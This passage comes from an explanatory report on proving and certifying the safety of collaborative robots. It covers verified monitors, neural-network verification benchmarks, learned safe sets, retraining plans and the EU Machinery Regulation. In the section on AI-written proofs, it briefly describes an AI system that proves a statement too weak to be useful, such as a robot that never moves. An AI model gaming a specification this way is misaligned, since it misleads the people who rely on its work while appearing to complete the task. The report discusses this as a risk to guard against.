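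The researchers also had the arm hit a measuring instrument five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and no reading exceeded its limit. These results support the energy calculation but not the tracking of people, because the researchers had entered the position of the "person" by hand. In the other experiments, a motion-tracking system located people far more precisely than a factory's cameras usually would. The proof also assumes that nobody adds to the force of the collision by moving into the arm.

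In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replaced the tracking system with ordinary cameras and a neural network. They measured how far the network's predictions were from people's true positions, and used these errors to calculate regions that should contain each joint of the body with a chosen probability. These regions were less than a seventh the volume of those based on worst-case walking speeds, so the arm needs to keep clear of much less space.

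In exchange, the guarantee becomes statistical. The researchers put the probability of a dangerous failure at no more than 9.5 in 10 million per hour, with 99.999 percent confidence. This limit is just inside the range for performance level d, but they describe it as "necessary but not sufficient" for that level. The limit applies only to conditions like those in their test data, in which a person spent 2.3 minutes of each hour within the robot's workspace. If someone spent 23 minutes there and failures were equally likely in each minute, the limit would be ten times as high, which corresponds to level b. The method also assumes that exactly one person is always present.

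### Building the ISO limits into the controller

A safety monitor judges an action after the controller has proposed it. A control barrier function makes the safety limit part of the calculation that produces the action. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, the function *h* is the smallest distance that the controller predicts between person and robot while the robot brakes, minus a required 0.25 metres. The controller may choose only motions that satisfy

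rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a fixed positive number. The smaller the remaining margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. With the paper's value of 9.65 for γ, a margin of 10 centimetres may shrink by no more than 0.97 metres per second.

The researchers simulated a Universal Robots UR10e arm doing a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds (a little over four hours), using recorded human movements. They compared ordinary separation monitoring with two controllers that used the barrier function.

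| Controller | Laps completed | Planned points reached | Average share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary separation monitoring | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.9% | not measured |
| Barrier function, held close to the path | 789 | 92.9% | 81% |

The controller that could leave its path was fastest, but it missed more than a third of its points and swung into the person's workspace. The third controller completed 19 times as many laps as under ordinary monitoring and mostly kept to its path.

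The researchers conclude that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", but in their own test on the real arm, the margin was sometimes negative while the arm was still moving towards the person. They explain that the person had moved faster than the controller had estimated, and that the arm could not reverse at once. In terms of the induction, the robot had accepted a step after which it could no longer keep the required distance. This was possible because the controller assumes that a person's measured acceleration stays the same while the robot brakes, whereas SARA shield allows for movement in any direction up to a fixed speed. The researchers suggest increasing the required distance, which would reduce the speed gain.

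The controller must also finish each calculation within 2 milliseconds. It missed this deadline in 0.0004 percent of cycles, or about once every eight minutes, and each time repeated its previous command. One repeated command is unlikely to matter, but the barrier condition does not cover it.

### When the assumptions fail

A proof applies to a real robot only while the robot behaves like the model. If oil on the floor halves the braking rate of the robot in the worked example, the version of the rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved for weakened brakes requires 2.63 metres instead of 1.45. The theorem is still true, but it no longer protects a robot whose unchanged code still uses 1.45 metres.

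Software can detect some of these mismatches. A tool called ModelPlex turns the proved model into a second check that runs on the robot. The check compares each new set of measurements with the last and tests whether the model could have produced the change. If the robot has braked more weakly than the model assumes, or a person has moved faster than *V*, the check triggers a safe action such as a stop. The check helps, but it reacts only after the mismatch has occurred, when the person may already be too close for the stop to succeed.

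The induction also assumes that stopping is safe. This is usually true for a wheeled robot on a level floor, but a two-legged robot that stops may fall, and an arm that stops may keep someone pinned. SARA shield limits the force of the initial impact and leaves the clamping that follows to a separate reaction. When stopping may be unsafe, engineers have to replace "can stop" with a more demanding property, such as "can reach a stable kneeling position" or "can stop and then release", and prove that every accepted step preserves it.

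The monitor can protect only the people it receives data about. If a sensor fails to detect someone, LeanSafeHRC can compute the level "safe" and let the robot continue without violating any of the three theorems. Mitsch and colleagues deal with limited sensor coverage by narrowing the robot's responsibility. Under their "passive orientation safety", the robot must be able to stop within the area its sensors cover, and any collision with an obstacle that comes from outside this area counts as the obstacle's fault. This rule is sensible for vehicles in marked lanes, but it would not have protected the man at the Washington bottling plant, who was probably kneeling outside the area the forklift's sensors covered.

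When a neural network detects the people, safety still depends on unproved software, but in the sensing system instead of the controller. This is progress, because detecting a person is a narrower task than running a robot, and engineers can measure how often it fails. But the chance of injury depends mostly on that failure rate, however rigorous the proof of the monitor is.

### When AI writes the proofs

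Until recently, the effort of writing proofs was a good reason to keep monitors small. The theorem prover that Mitsch and colleagues used completed 85 percent of the proof steps automatically, but the researchers had to supply the crucial ones. These included the invariants, which are statements that stay true from one cycle to the next, such as "the gap is larger than the braking distance". Few robot makers have the expertise to find them.

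AI has greatly reduced this effort. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). A proof about a robot's brakes needs much less mathematics. If AI can supply the invariants and the routine steps, a team could prove the motion and the program together, closing the gap between the two projects described above, and redo the proof whenever the monitor changes. According to Rashid, earlier machine-checked work on robots has mostly verified models of paper designs and has rarely produced a monitor that can run.

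A proof checker accepts only valid steps, so an inspector does not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof or read all of it. The inspector does have to read the statement the proof establishes. Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what it means, but a statement about a robot contains choices that people can get wrong, such as whether contact with a stopped robot counts as a collision and whether the robot is responsible for people behind it.

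An AI system required to deliver a proof may also prove a statement too weak to be useful. For example, a robot that never moves satisfies passive safety. Mitsch and colleagues guarded against this by also proving that their robots can do useful work, such as reaching a given point and crossing an intersection if other traffic keeps moving. A buyer could ask for both kinds of theorem, and for an example of a dangerous controller that fails the test.

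The numbers in the statement still have to come from the workplace. An inspector can time the robot's braking with its heaviest load on the worst floor in the building, and can check from a log that the software never takes longer than 0.1 seconds between decisions. People's speed is harder to settle, because the standard value of 1.6 metres per second describes walking. If someone runs towards the robot at 3 metres per second, the same formula requires 2.36 metres, and a robot that relies on 1.45 metres may still be moving when they meet.

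## Learned controllers: what can be proved, and what happens when they change

A safety monitor can protect people even if nobody has proved anything about the controller it checks. But the monitor often relies on a neural network to detect people, and a balancing robot may need a learned controller (a trained neural network instead of code written by a programmer) just to stop safely. Researchers have therefore tried to prove properties of the networks themselves.

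### Forty-five networks that advise aircraft

The standard early test case was ACAS Xu, a system under development to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding by telling them whether to turn and how sharply. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for a certified aircraft computer. They then tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes.

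A neural network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's values by learned numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In ACAS Xu this function is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 of these units. It takes five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It produces five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

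Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that these tests could not rule out wrong advice for inputs between the tested ones. They wrote a program that searches for any input that violates a stated property. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

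| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | held in 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | held in 1, failed in 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | held in all |
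| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | held |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | failed |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | held |

The 35 failures were harmless. The networks tended to repeat their previous advice, which the researchers judged acceptable, so the property they had written was wrong. The single failure near the end of the table was a real mistake, in which the network's advice differed from that of the table it was meant to replace. Signs of the problem had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

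All ten properties concern the advice. None guarantees that two aircraft will avoid colliding if they follow it. Proving that would also require a model of how aircraft fly, and Katz and colleagues left it for later work. They also used rounded arithmetic to save time, and acknowledged that rounding errors could in principle make a result wrong.

### Why even a small network is hard to check

A network with two units shows the difficulty. Both units receive the same input *x*, which lies between −1 and 1, and the output is the difference between them:

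y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The output is always 0. The quickest way to check a network, interval arithmetic, keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

1. The input *x* lies between −1 and 1.
2. Each unit's output therefore lies between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest possible difference is 0 − 1 = −1, and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1.

The answer, "between −1 and 1", is true but too loose to prove, for example, that *y* stays below 0.5. The calculation has lost the fact that both units received the same number. Splitting the problem into two cases and keeping *x* as a symbol recovers it:

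- If *x* is negative, both units output 0, so y = 0 − 0 = 0.
- If *x* is zero or positive, both units output *x*, so y = x − x = 0.

Splitting alone would not have been enough. With *x* between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic still gives a difference between −1 and 1.

Every ReLU unit can be on or off, so a network with *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ cases. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. In practice, the bounds on a unit's input often show that it is always on or always off, which rules out most cases. Once the researchers had split about a tenth of the units, checking on and off separately for each, the rest often needed no splitting. Even so, checking the first property in 41 networks took about 1.5 million splits and 110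 hours of computing.

### What verification tools can handle now

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. In 2026, 13 tools attempted up to 3,373 tasks in the main track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). For each task, a tool had to prove a property or find an input that violated it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 tasks, or 94 percent. It tracks how its bounds depend on the inputs, as in the symbolic version of the example, and splits cases only where the bounds are too loose.

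The ACAS Xu networks are no longer a hard test for verification tools. Three tools settled all 186 tasks, including the five that had no answer in 2017, with a limit of 116 seconds per task. The property being checked held in 139 tasks and failed in 47.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks in the main track. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, but one from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place, a count that includes missing counterexamples. A verification tool is a complicated program that nobody has proved correct, so an inspector who accepts its answer is trusting more unproved software. The organisers eventually want tools to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds. A separate program could then check the proof.

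The competition's networks vary greatly in size, which engineers usually measure by the number of parameters, the values learned in training.

| Network | Parameters | What the tools have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple machines | 1,000 to 4,000 | the machine stays within its limits from every certified state |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the advice is right across ranges of distance, angle and speed |
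| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | the label stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | the label stays the same after small changes to one or more pixels |

Models that control robots are much larger. OpenVLA, an open-source model released in 2024, turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as the largest network in the competition and half a million times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

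The gap is wider than the difference in parameter count, because the type of network and the range of inputs also matter. OpenVLA is a transformer, and a transformer's internal calculations are harder to bound than ReLU units. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers, because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible, and these small networks label only about 60 percent of test images correctly. Verifying the large image classifier is feasible in a competition only because each task covers tiny changes to a single image. Even for small changes to images, the best tool settled only 38 of 60 tasks in a set chosen to be difficult.

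### A person is not a condition on pixels

Even with faster tools, an engineer would first have to state the property to be proved. This is possible for ACAS Xu because one of the inputs is a distance. A robot's camera supplies only colour values, 150,528 of them for an image of the size that VGGNet16 takes. To state that the arm must stop when a person is within a metre, the engineer would need a formula that picks out exactly the images that show a person that close. Nobody has such a formula, and the robot could use it in place of the network if it existed.

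Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness instead. They take one image that the network labels correctly and prove that the label stays the same for every image that differs from it only slightly. In a competition benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. At 30 frames per second, a camera on a robot walking at 1 metre per second moves about 33 millimetres between frames, over 3,000 times as far.

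The benchmark closest to detecting people uses a simplified version of YOLO, an object detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the object after any small change to the image. A proof is useful evidence that camera noise will not make the detector miss an object, but it doesn't cover a worker in a posture that none of the starting images showed.

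Another approach allows the condition to be stated in metres. In one benchmark, a network generates images of a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verification tool treats the two as a single network with five inputs: the distance and four numbers that vary the scene. It checks whether the estimate always stays close to the chosen distance. The best tools settled 20 of 21 tasks, proving the property in 8 and finding a counterexample in 12.

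This kind of proof covers only the images that the first network can generate. If the network cannot generate an image of a worker kneeling beside a forklift, as the man who died in Washington State was, the proof does not cover that situation. Someone still has to measure how often the detector misses real people.

### Learning which states are safe

Even with exact measurements of where everything is, a robot's controller must still determine from which positions and speeds it can stop in time. A short formula is enough for a wheeled robot on a flat floor. But the state of a six-joint arm has 12 numbers, a position and a speed for each joint, and calculating the exact set of safe states is usually impossible.

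Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, trained a network to estimate this set:

1. They picked a random posture and a random direction of motion.
2. An optimisation program found the highest speed from which the arm could come to rest within 45 time steps without hitting an obstacle or exceeding its limits.
3. They repeated this 600,000 times, which took about ten hours, and trained a network to predict the highest speed for any posture and direction.
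4. During work, the controller planned ahead so that at least one future state in its plan stayed below the predicted speed, reduced by a safety margin.

Standard theory requires that from every state in such a set, some action must keep the robot inside. The researchers defined looser properties, under which the robot may leave the set if it can return within a fixed number of steps. They proved that each of three kinds of controller remains safe if the set has the appropriate looser property, but wrote that this "cannot be guaranteed" for a learned set.

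They then checked these properties at 100,000 states near the edge of the learned set, where violations are most likely. The strict property failed for 0.91 percent of the states and the loosest for 0.02 percent. For a second set, covering five joints, the figures were 0.72 and 0.071 percent.

The proved theorems therefore do not establish that the actual controller is safe, and the measurements do not give a statistical guarantee either. They show how common bad states are in a sample, but a robot at work does not visit states at random. One bad state in 5,000 might never matter, or it might lie on a path the arm follows every minute. The camera system from Munich, by contrast, came with a limit on dangerous failures per hour and a stated confidence, though only for conditions like those in its test data.

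The researchers added a fallback that brings the arm to rest when the controller can no longer find a safe plan. In 400 simulated runs, the best version failed less than 2 percent of the time when the safety margin was above 30 percent. A much simpler controller, which required every plan to end with the arm standing still, never failed, but it did the task less well than the controllers that used the learned safe set. By the researchers' measure, it always performed more than 30 percent worse than the best possible, compared with 15 to 18 percent worse for the controllers that used the learned set.

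The team also ran one version on a real six-joint arm, which followed a box in a person's hand past fixed obstacles without breaking any limits. But the learned set accounted only for those obstacles, and the researchers leave moving ones, which would include people, to future work.

The network has two hidden layers of 256 units, which is small enough for today's verification tools. The hard part is the statement to be proved, that some safe action exists from every state in the set, because it involves the physics of the arm. The competition's safety certificates have this form, with the physics built into the network. Three tools settled all 12 of those tasks, proving six certificates correct and six wrong. But the machines in those tasks have states described by two to six numbers, and the simulated arms needed eight or ten.

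### Robot foundation models and industrial readiness

A robotic foundation model is a large model, trained on varied data, that people can adapt to many tasks and robots with little extra engineering. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed how ready these models are for factories. They judged 324 models that can handle objects against 149 criteria, including safety, fast response, reliable perception and installation cost. They used a language model to help make the 48,276 judgements and compared its decisions with those of experts.

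Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, and most did well in one narrow area. Whoever installs a low-scoring model has to supply what is missing, but a low score does not mean that a robot is dangerous, since some criteria have nothing to do with injuries. The researchers made the judging conservative, so some models may be more capable than their scores suggest.

Many of these models accept instructions in ordinary language, including safety instructions. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a survey covering tasks such as inserting, polishing and cutting, reports that models still translate limits on force, area and tolerance into physical terms incorrectly. One reason is that recordings of failed and nearly failed contacts are scarce. So if a model answers "I will press gently" and then moves slowly, neither the answer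 nor the slow movement is evidence of how hard it presses.

Force can be wrong even when the movement looks right, because a small error in position can produce a large force against something stiff. Suppose an arm and the body it touches together give way by 1 millimetre for every 25 newtons. If the model sets the target position 6 millimetres too deep, an error an observer would hardly notice, the arm presses with 150 newtons, more than the 140 allowed against the breastbone.

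Zhang and colleagues recommend turning an instruction such as "do not exceed 5 N on cable" into a formal limit that a separate safety layer enforces. This is much better than relying on the model to follow the instruction, because an inspector can test the limit with a force gauge. Someone still has to check that the number in the safety layer matches the instruction. Such limits are also harder to prove than a stopping distance, because the physics changes abruptly when a tool touches, sticks or starts to slide.

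### Updates that reach a whole fleet

All the evidence so far concerns a particular version of the software. The most familiar way to change the software is a remote update, like the one Cruise prepared for its driverless taxis after the San Francisco accident. A mistake in such an update would reach the whole fleet as fast as a correction would.

Retraining a network to correct its advice in one situation may alter its advice in another, because training can change every weight. With ordinary code, a programmer who repairs one line can often show which functions depend on it. When the ACAS Xu developers retrain the network that gave inconsistent advice, every proof about that network becomes invalid. The proofs about the other 44 networks still hold, because those networks' weights have not changed.

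Proofs on small networks can be repeated quickly. All 186 ACAS Xu checks finish within six hours, so developers could run them after every change. No comparable proofs exist for a robot model with billions of parameters, so developers have to rely on tests.

### Robots that learn while they work

A robot can also keep learning after delivery. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this kind of learning in *DayDreamer*, though only in a laboratory. Their four-legged robot started on its back and learned to stand up and walk in about an hour. When they then began pushing it, it learned in about ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back on its feet.

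Quick adaptation is useful to a factory whose floor or products change. But a controller that changes every ten minutes cannot build up a safety record, because the count of failure-free hours restarts with each version. Two robots that were identical when new may also behave differently after a week, so testing one provides less evidence about the other.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish safety while a robot explores from safety while it carries out what it has learned. Safety is harder to ensure during exploration, because the robot has to try actions whose effects it cannot yet predict. An external monitor can block dangerous actions, as long as learning cannot alter the monitor, its settings or the network that detects people.

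A manufacturer can also limit what the robot learns. If the network that chose boxes in the Milan experiments had kept learning after deployment, its mistakes would still only have wasted time.

### Language models that write or issue commands

In some systems, the control program is written only after someone gives an instruction. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential example called Code as Policies. For each request, a language model writes a new program using functions that the developers supplied for finding objects and moving a robot.

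A short program is easier to inspect than the weights of a network. Software could reject any program that contains a movement command without a speed limit. But Song and colleagues warn that generated programs may contain invalid operations, unsafe sequences of actions or logic that ignores physical limits. Many of these faults can't be detected from the code alone. For example, whether it is safe to put a hot pan at a certain point on a table depends on whether someone's hand is there.

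An earlier system, SayCan, gave the language model less freedom by letting it choose only from a fixed set of skills. The system also estimated whether each skill was feasible at that moment. A tester can examine every skill separately, but not every order in which the robot might use them. With 20 skills, there are 3.2 million sequences of five.

A general-purpose model can also plan a robot's work without extra training on robot data. Song and colleagues cite VILA, a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4V this way. They warn that a language model's plan may make sense in words but be physically impossible to carry out.

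If a robot uses a model that runs on another company's servers, that company can change the model without anyone at the plant touching the robot. The checksum of the safety settings would still match. To keep its test results valid, the plant therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version, or a copy it controls.

### Which evidence survives a change

Whether old evidence remains valid depends on which part changed. The table applies to a robot with a task controller, a network that detects people and a separate monitor.

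| Evidence | If only the task controller changes | If only the person-detecting network changes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the monitor's program is correct | still valid | still valid |
| Measured stopping times | still valid within the same loads, speeds and postures | still valid |
| Measured contact forces | measure again if the arm can take new paths | still valid for the same movements |
| Proofs about the changed network | run again | run again |
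| Measured rate of missed people | check again if the cameras move with the robot | measure again |
| Failure-free hours of the whole robot | start again, unless someone can show that the change does not matter | start again |

If a new controller makes a humanoid lean forward as it walks, the cameras on its head view people from a different angle. This may change the detection network's error rate even though the network itself hasn't changed, an effect that is easy to overlook.

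Manufacturers can reuse recordings from earlier tests even when the results no longer apply. A manufacturer that has recorded thousands of people approaching a robot can run a new detection network on all the recordings overnight. This works less well for a new controller because, as in the Tempe case, once the machine moves differently, the recording no longer matches what its sensors would pick up.

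### Agreeing on changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices faced the same problem with software that improves through retraining. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a device together with a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but any change outside the plan may need one.

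A similar plan could work well for a robot if the changes are narrow. For example, a manufacturer might want to retrain its person-detecting network every three months to cope with new warehouses. The plan could allow new weights but no change to the cameras, the monitor or the stopping distances. It could require the new network to detect the person in each of 30,000 recorded approaches that the developers never used for training. If the network missed nobody, the manufacturer could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches under similar conditions.

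That test is demanding, but far from enough for performance level d. If people approach the robot 12 times an hour and every miss is a dangerous failure, the limit of one failure in a million hours allows one miss in 12 million approaches. Showing that the robot meets this limit would take about 36 million approaches without a miss. Under the plan, the robot would therefore have to keep a second form of protection, such as a laser scanner, that the retraining cannot affect.

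A plan also has to limit how often a manufacturer may retake the test. A network whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developers tried 20 such networks and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64 percent. An independent tester could hold the recordings, replace them from time to time and count the attempts.

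The medical comparison has limits. Many AI medical devices interpret scans for a doctor, who can question the result, but nobody can review a robot's decision in the half second before it moves. A plan also has to describe changes in advance, which is difficult for a robot that learns continuously, and no plan can describe every program that a language model might write. For those systems, the plan could instead require that the monitor, the force limits and the list of functions a program may use stay the same.

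## The EU Machinery Regulation: certifying software that learns

The FDA reviews a plan for a medical device's future changes before the maker may carry them out. Europe's rules for robots leave more of the judgement about changes to the maker. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027, and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers most machines sold or put to use in the EU that have powered moving parts, but not cars or machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. Machines already on the market under the old directive can stay on sale.

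A maker must show through a conformity assessment that the machine meets a long list of health and safety requirements, and then attach the CE mark. Some requirements sound absolute, such as the rule that errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations. Nobody could prove this of a program as large as Toyota's. Under a general clause, however, if the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the maker must come as close to it as possible.

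### Software as a safety component

A safety component is a part that a company sells separately to perform a safety function. Its failure would endanger people, but the machine could work without it. The Regulation's definition covers a "physical or digital component, including software", so a company that sells a person-detection program for other firms' robots has the same kind of duties as one that sells light curtains. Both must assess the risks, keep technical documentation for ten years and attach the CE mark.

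Software that a robot maker writes for its own robots is not a safety component in this sense, because nobody sells it separately. The safety requirements still apply to it as part of the machine. They also apply to a robot that lacks only the software for its intended task, since the Regulation counts such a robot as a machine.

### When a notified body must take part

Most industrial robots need no outside assessment. The Regulation's first annex lists the exceptions in two parts, A and B.

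| Product | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in Part A | learned safety functions, vehicle lifts, cartridge-operated tools | always a notified body |
| Listed in Part B | devices that detect people, logic units for safety functions, chainsaws | the maker, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
| Not listed | most industrial robots | the maker |

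Part A has two entries for learned software. One covers separately sold safety components that protect people through a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other covers machines with such a system built in, but applies only to that system.

The maker can choose among three procedures. A notified body can examine the design, and the maker then checks that every unit matches it. The notified body can instead approve and monitor the maker's whole quality system, or examine a single machine, which suits one-off installations.

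The Machinery Regulation reserves Part A for products with a serious inherent risk and at least one further problem, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology. Both are true of learned safety functions today. If good standards appear, the European Commission can move these products to Part B, and makers that follow the standards could then assess their own products.

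A robot arm sold without a tool or a task usually counts as partly completed machinery, which does not go through the regulation's conformity assessment procedures. If the arm has a learned person detector built in, the duty to involve a notified body appears to fall on the integrator who completes the machine. The integrator did not train the detector and may know little about how it works, so the arm's maker will have to supply the evidence for the assessment.

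### Changes a robot may not make to itself

The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the robot's "learning phase". The packing arm described earlier could learn to pick parts in a faster order, but not to let people come closer than the 1.19 metres it needs to stop.

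The Regulation does not define "settings or rules", so it is unclear whether the weights of a neural network count. If they do, a manufacturer could let a person detector keep learning in use only by showing that no update would make it miss someone. Nobody can yet show that for a network of realistic size. In practice, the ban probably limits learning after delivery to software that performs no safety function.

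Two more requirements apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with some autonomy. Someone must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe, and the machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". An inspector can test an arm's movement space by commanding the arm to leave it. The task is harder to specify if the robot takes instructions in ordinary language, because each new instruction may describe a task that nobody defined in advance.

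### Changes the maker planned

A plant that alters a robot can become its legal manufacturer, with all of a manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. This happens if the change is a "substantial modification", which has to meet four conditions:

1. Someone makes the change, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
2. The maker did not foresee or plan it.
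3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

These conditions work better for a plant that installs a bigger motor than for one that retrains a network. Suppose a plant retrains its robot's person detector without the maker's involvement, and the detector then misses more people. That meets the first three conditions. If the plant has to connect a laser scanner to the safety controller to compensate, the change is substantial. But if restoring the old weights would be enough, no new protection is necessary, and the plant could argue that the change was not substantial even though it made the robot more dangerous.

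The regulation's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the maker planned. A maker can therefore sell a robot with a plan to retrain its network every quarter, and release each new version without triggering a new assessment under this rule. The definition does not specify how detailed the plan must be, whereas an FDA change plan must describe the test methods as well as the changes.

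The maker has other duties that limit this freedom. Its original risk assessment must include hazards foreseeable as part of the machine's "intended evolution". Units it sells later must still meet the requirements, and the maker must correct, withdraw or recall any product that it has reason to believe does not meet them. If a notified body examines a detector that the maker intends to retrain, it would be sensible to examine the retraining plan and its pass mark too.

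### What the machine must record

The Regulation responds directly to the problem that nobody can see what safety software is doing. It requires several kinds of record.

| Record | Machines it applies to | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Which software needed for safe operation is installed | all | available at all times |
| Evidence of any intervention in the software, or change to it or its configuration | all | no period in that clause |
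| Log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale | all | five years after the upload |
| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | those with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy | one year |

The version log records which software was running at the time of an incident, which investigators need to know before they can replay what happened. The evidence of interventions must cover both legitimate and illegitimate changes, so it could reveal a technician who raised a speed limit to save time as well as an intruder who did it from outside.

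A European standard, EN 50742, will give makers a way to meet the rules on tampering and interventions. The final draft was out for a vote in October 2026, according to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking. Makers would rate each safety function from 0, for fully isolated networks, to 3, for machines that someone will almost certainly attack. They could then apply the draft's own measures or IEC 62443, an established set of industrial security standards. Other people must be able to read the logs, so a maker that uses its own binary format has to document it well enough for someone else to write a converter. If a digital record is impracticable, physical evidence such as a broken seal is enough.

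When the safety controller's data shows signs of tampering, the machine has to enter a safe state. A humanoid needs its balancing software to do this, but someone may have tampered with that software.

The one-year record of decisions comes closest to the ethical black box that Winfield and Jirotka proposed, but the Regulation does not specify which data the record must contain. A camera that produces 30 small images a second, each with 150,528 colour values, generates about 32 terabytes of uncompressed data in a year of single shifts. A log that stores only the label, the score and the time, at 20 bytes per image, would need about 4 gigabytes. Most makers will presumably prefer the small log. Investigators could see from it that the detector reported "no person" just before an accident, but without the images they could not rerun the network to find out why.

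Conventional machines do not have to keep this record. The driverless forklift that killed a man at the Washington bottling plant followed fixed rules, so the requirement would not have applied to it. A different rule might have helped him. It lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself only if this does not lead to a hazardous situation.

The five-year log and the one-year record of decision data exist "exclusively" to show authorities, on reasoned request, that the machine complies. The Regulation gives an injured worker no right to see them. A court could order the maker to disclose evidence under the new Product Liability Directive, but the maker might argue that the word "exclusively" rules this out, and after a year the decision data may be gone.

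### Source code and network weights

Authorities can also demand source code or "programming logic" if they give reasons and need it to check that the machine meets the safety requirements. The Machinery Regulation defines source code as the currently installed version of the software, written in a programming language so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans".

The weights of a neural network do not fit this definition because they are numbers produced by training, and no programmer wrote them in any language. The code around them does fit, but an authority could read all of it without finding out whether the detector recognises a kneeling person.

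The term "programming logic" might cover more, but the Regulation does not define it. An authority could more safely base a request on the maker's separate duty to supply all the information and documentation necessary to demonstrate conformity. It could reasonably argue that this includes the weights, the test results and a description of the training data. With the weights and the code, the authority could run the detector on its own recordings of people, which would be far more useful than reading either.

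The rules on tampering also help, because they require the maker to identify and protect any data critical for safety, which seems to include the weights of a person detector. If the machine displays a checksum of the weights, an inspector can confirm that it is running the network the notified body examined. But the duty to collect evidence of changes refers to software installed on the machine, so a change to a network on another company's servers might leave no trace in the robot.

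### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

Most learned systems stop learning before they go on sale. The maker trains the network, freezes its weights and installs the same copy in every robot. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and specialists disagree about whether the term covers a network that no longer learns.

The case for excluding a frozen network starts with the wording of Part A, which refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches". If every use of machine learning were self-evolving, the word "self-evolving" would add nothing. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats self-evolving behaviour and machine learning as separate properties, and the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) also lists both in describing what the Regulation means by AI. A frozen network does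 not change itself, and it should produce the same output every time it receives exactly the same input. Other passages, such as those on the learning phase and on a machine's "intended evolution", also seem to describe machines that change after they are sold.

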